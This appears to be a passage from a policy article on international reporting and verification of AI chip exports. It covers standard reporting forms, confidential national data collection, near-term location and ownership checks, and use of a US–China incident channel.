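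A standard form would be the easiest thing to prepare, since drafters could start from the monthly American reports. An international form would also need to list, for each group of chips, the country where they are and the home countries of their owner and main user. In the invented example, the Malaysian and Chinese entries would then show that the chips were in Malaysia and that a Chinese developer was using them.

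Governments will also need powers to collect the data and a promise to protect it. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that Malaysia should first set up a secure and confidential way for operators to report. Operators could give full details to their own government, which would publish only national totals. Malaysia could also extend its planned law to chips outside American export controls, including any Chinese chips that its data centres import, to give it a fuller record.

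According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some checks could be ready in about a year. The paper groups the checks by whether the chips are still where they should be, whether the buyer or renter is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the computing power for a prohibited purpose. The methods are meant for American export controls, and officials, exporters or accredited auditors would carry them out, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help to monitor international agreements. A first international text should probably rely on the checks of location and ownership, because use is much harder to verify and governments would argue about which uses to prohibit.

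The US–China incident channel offers a smaller opening for chip reporting. Its rules are not public and may not exist yet, so the two governments could still agree that an alert must name the data centres involved and the owner of the chips. Neither would have to disclose anything in normal times. But to send such an alert after a serious accident, each government would need to know where its companies' chips were and who was renting them, so officials who had prepared for one would already have much of the data for a yearly return.
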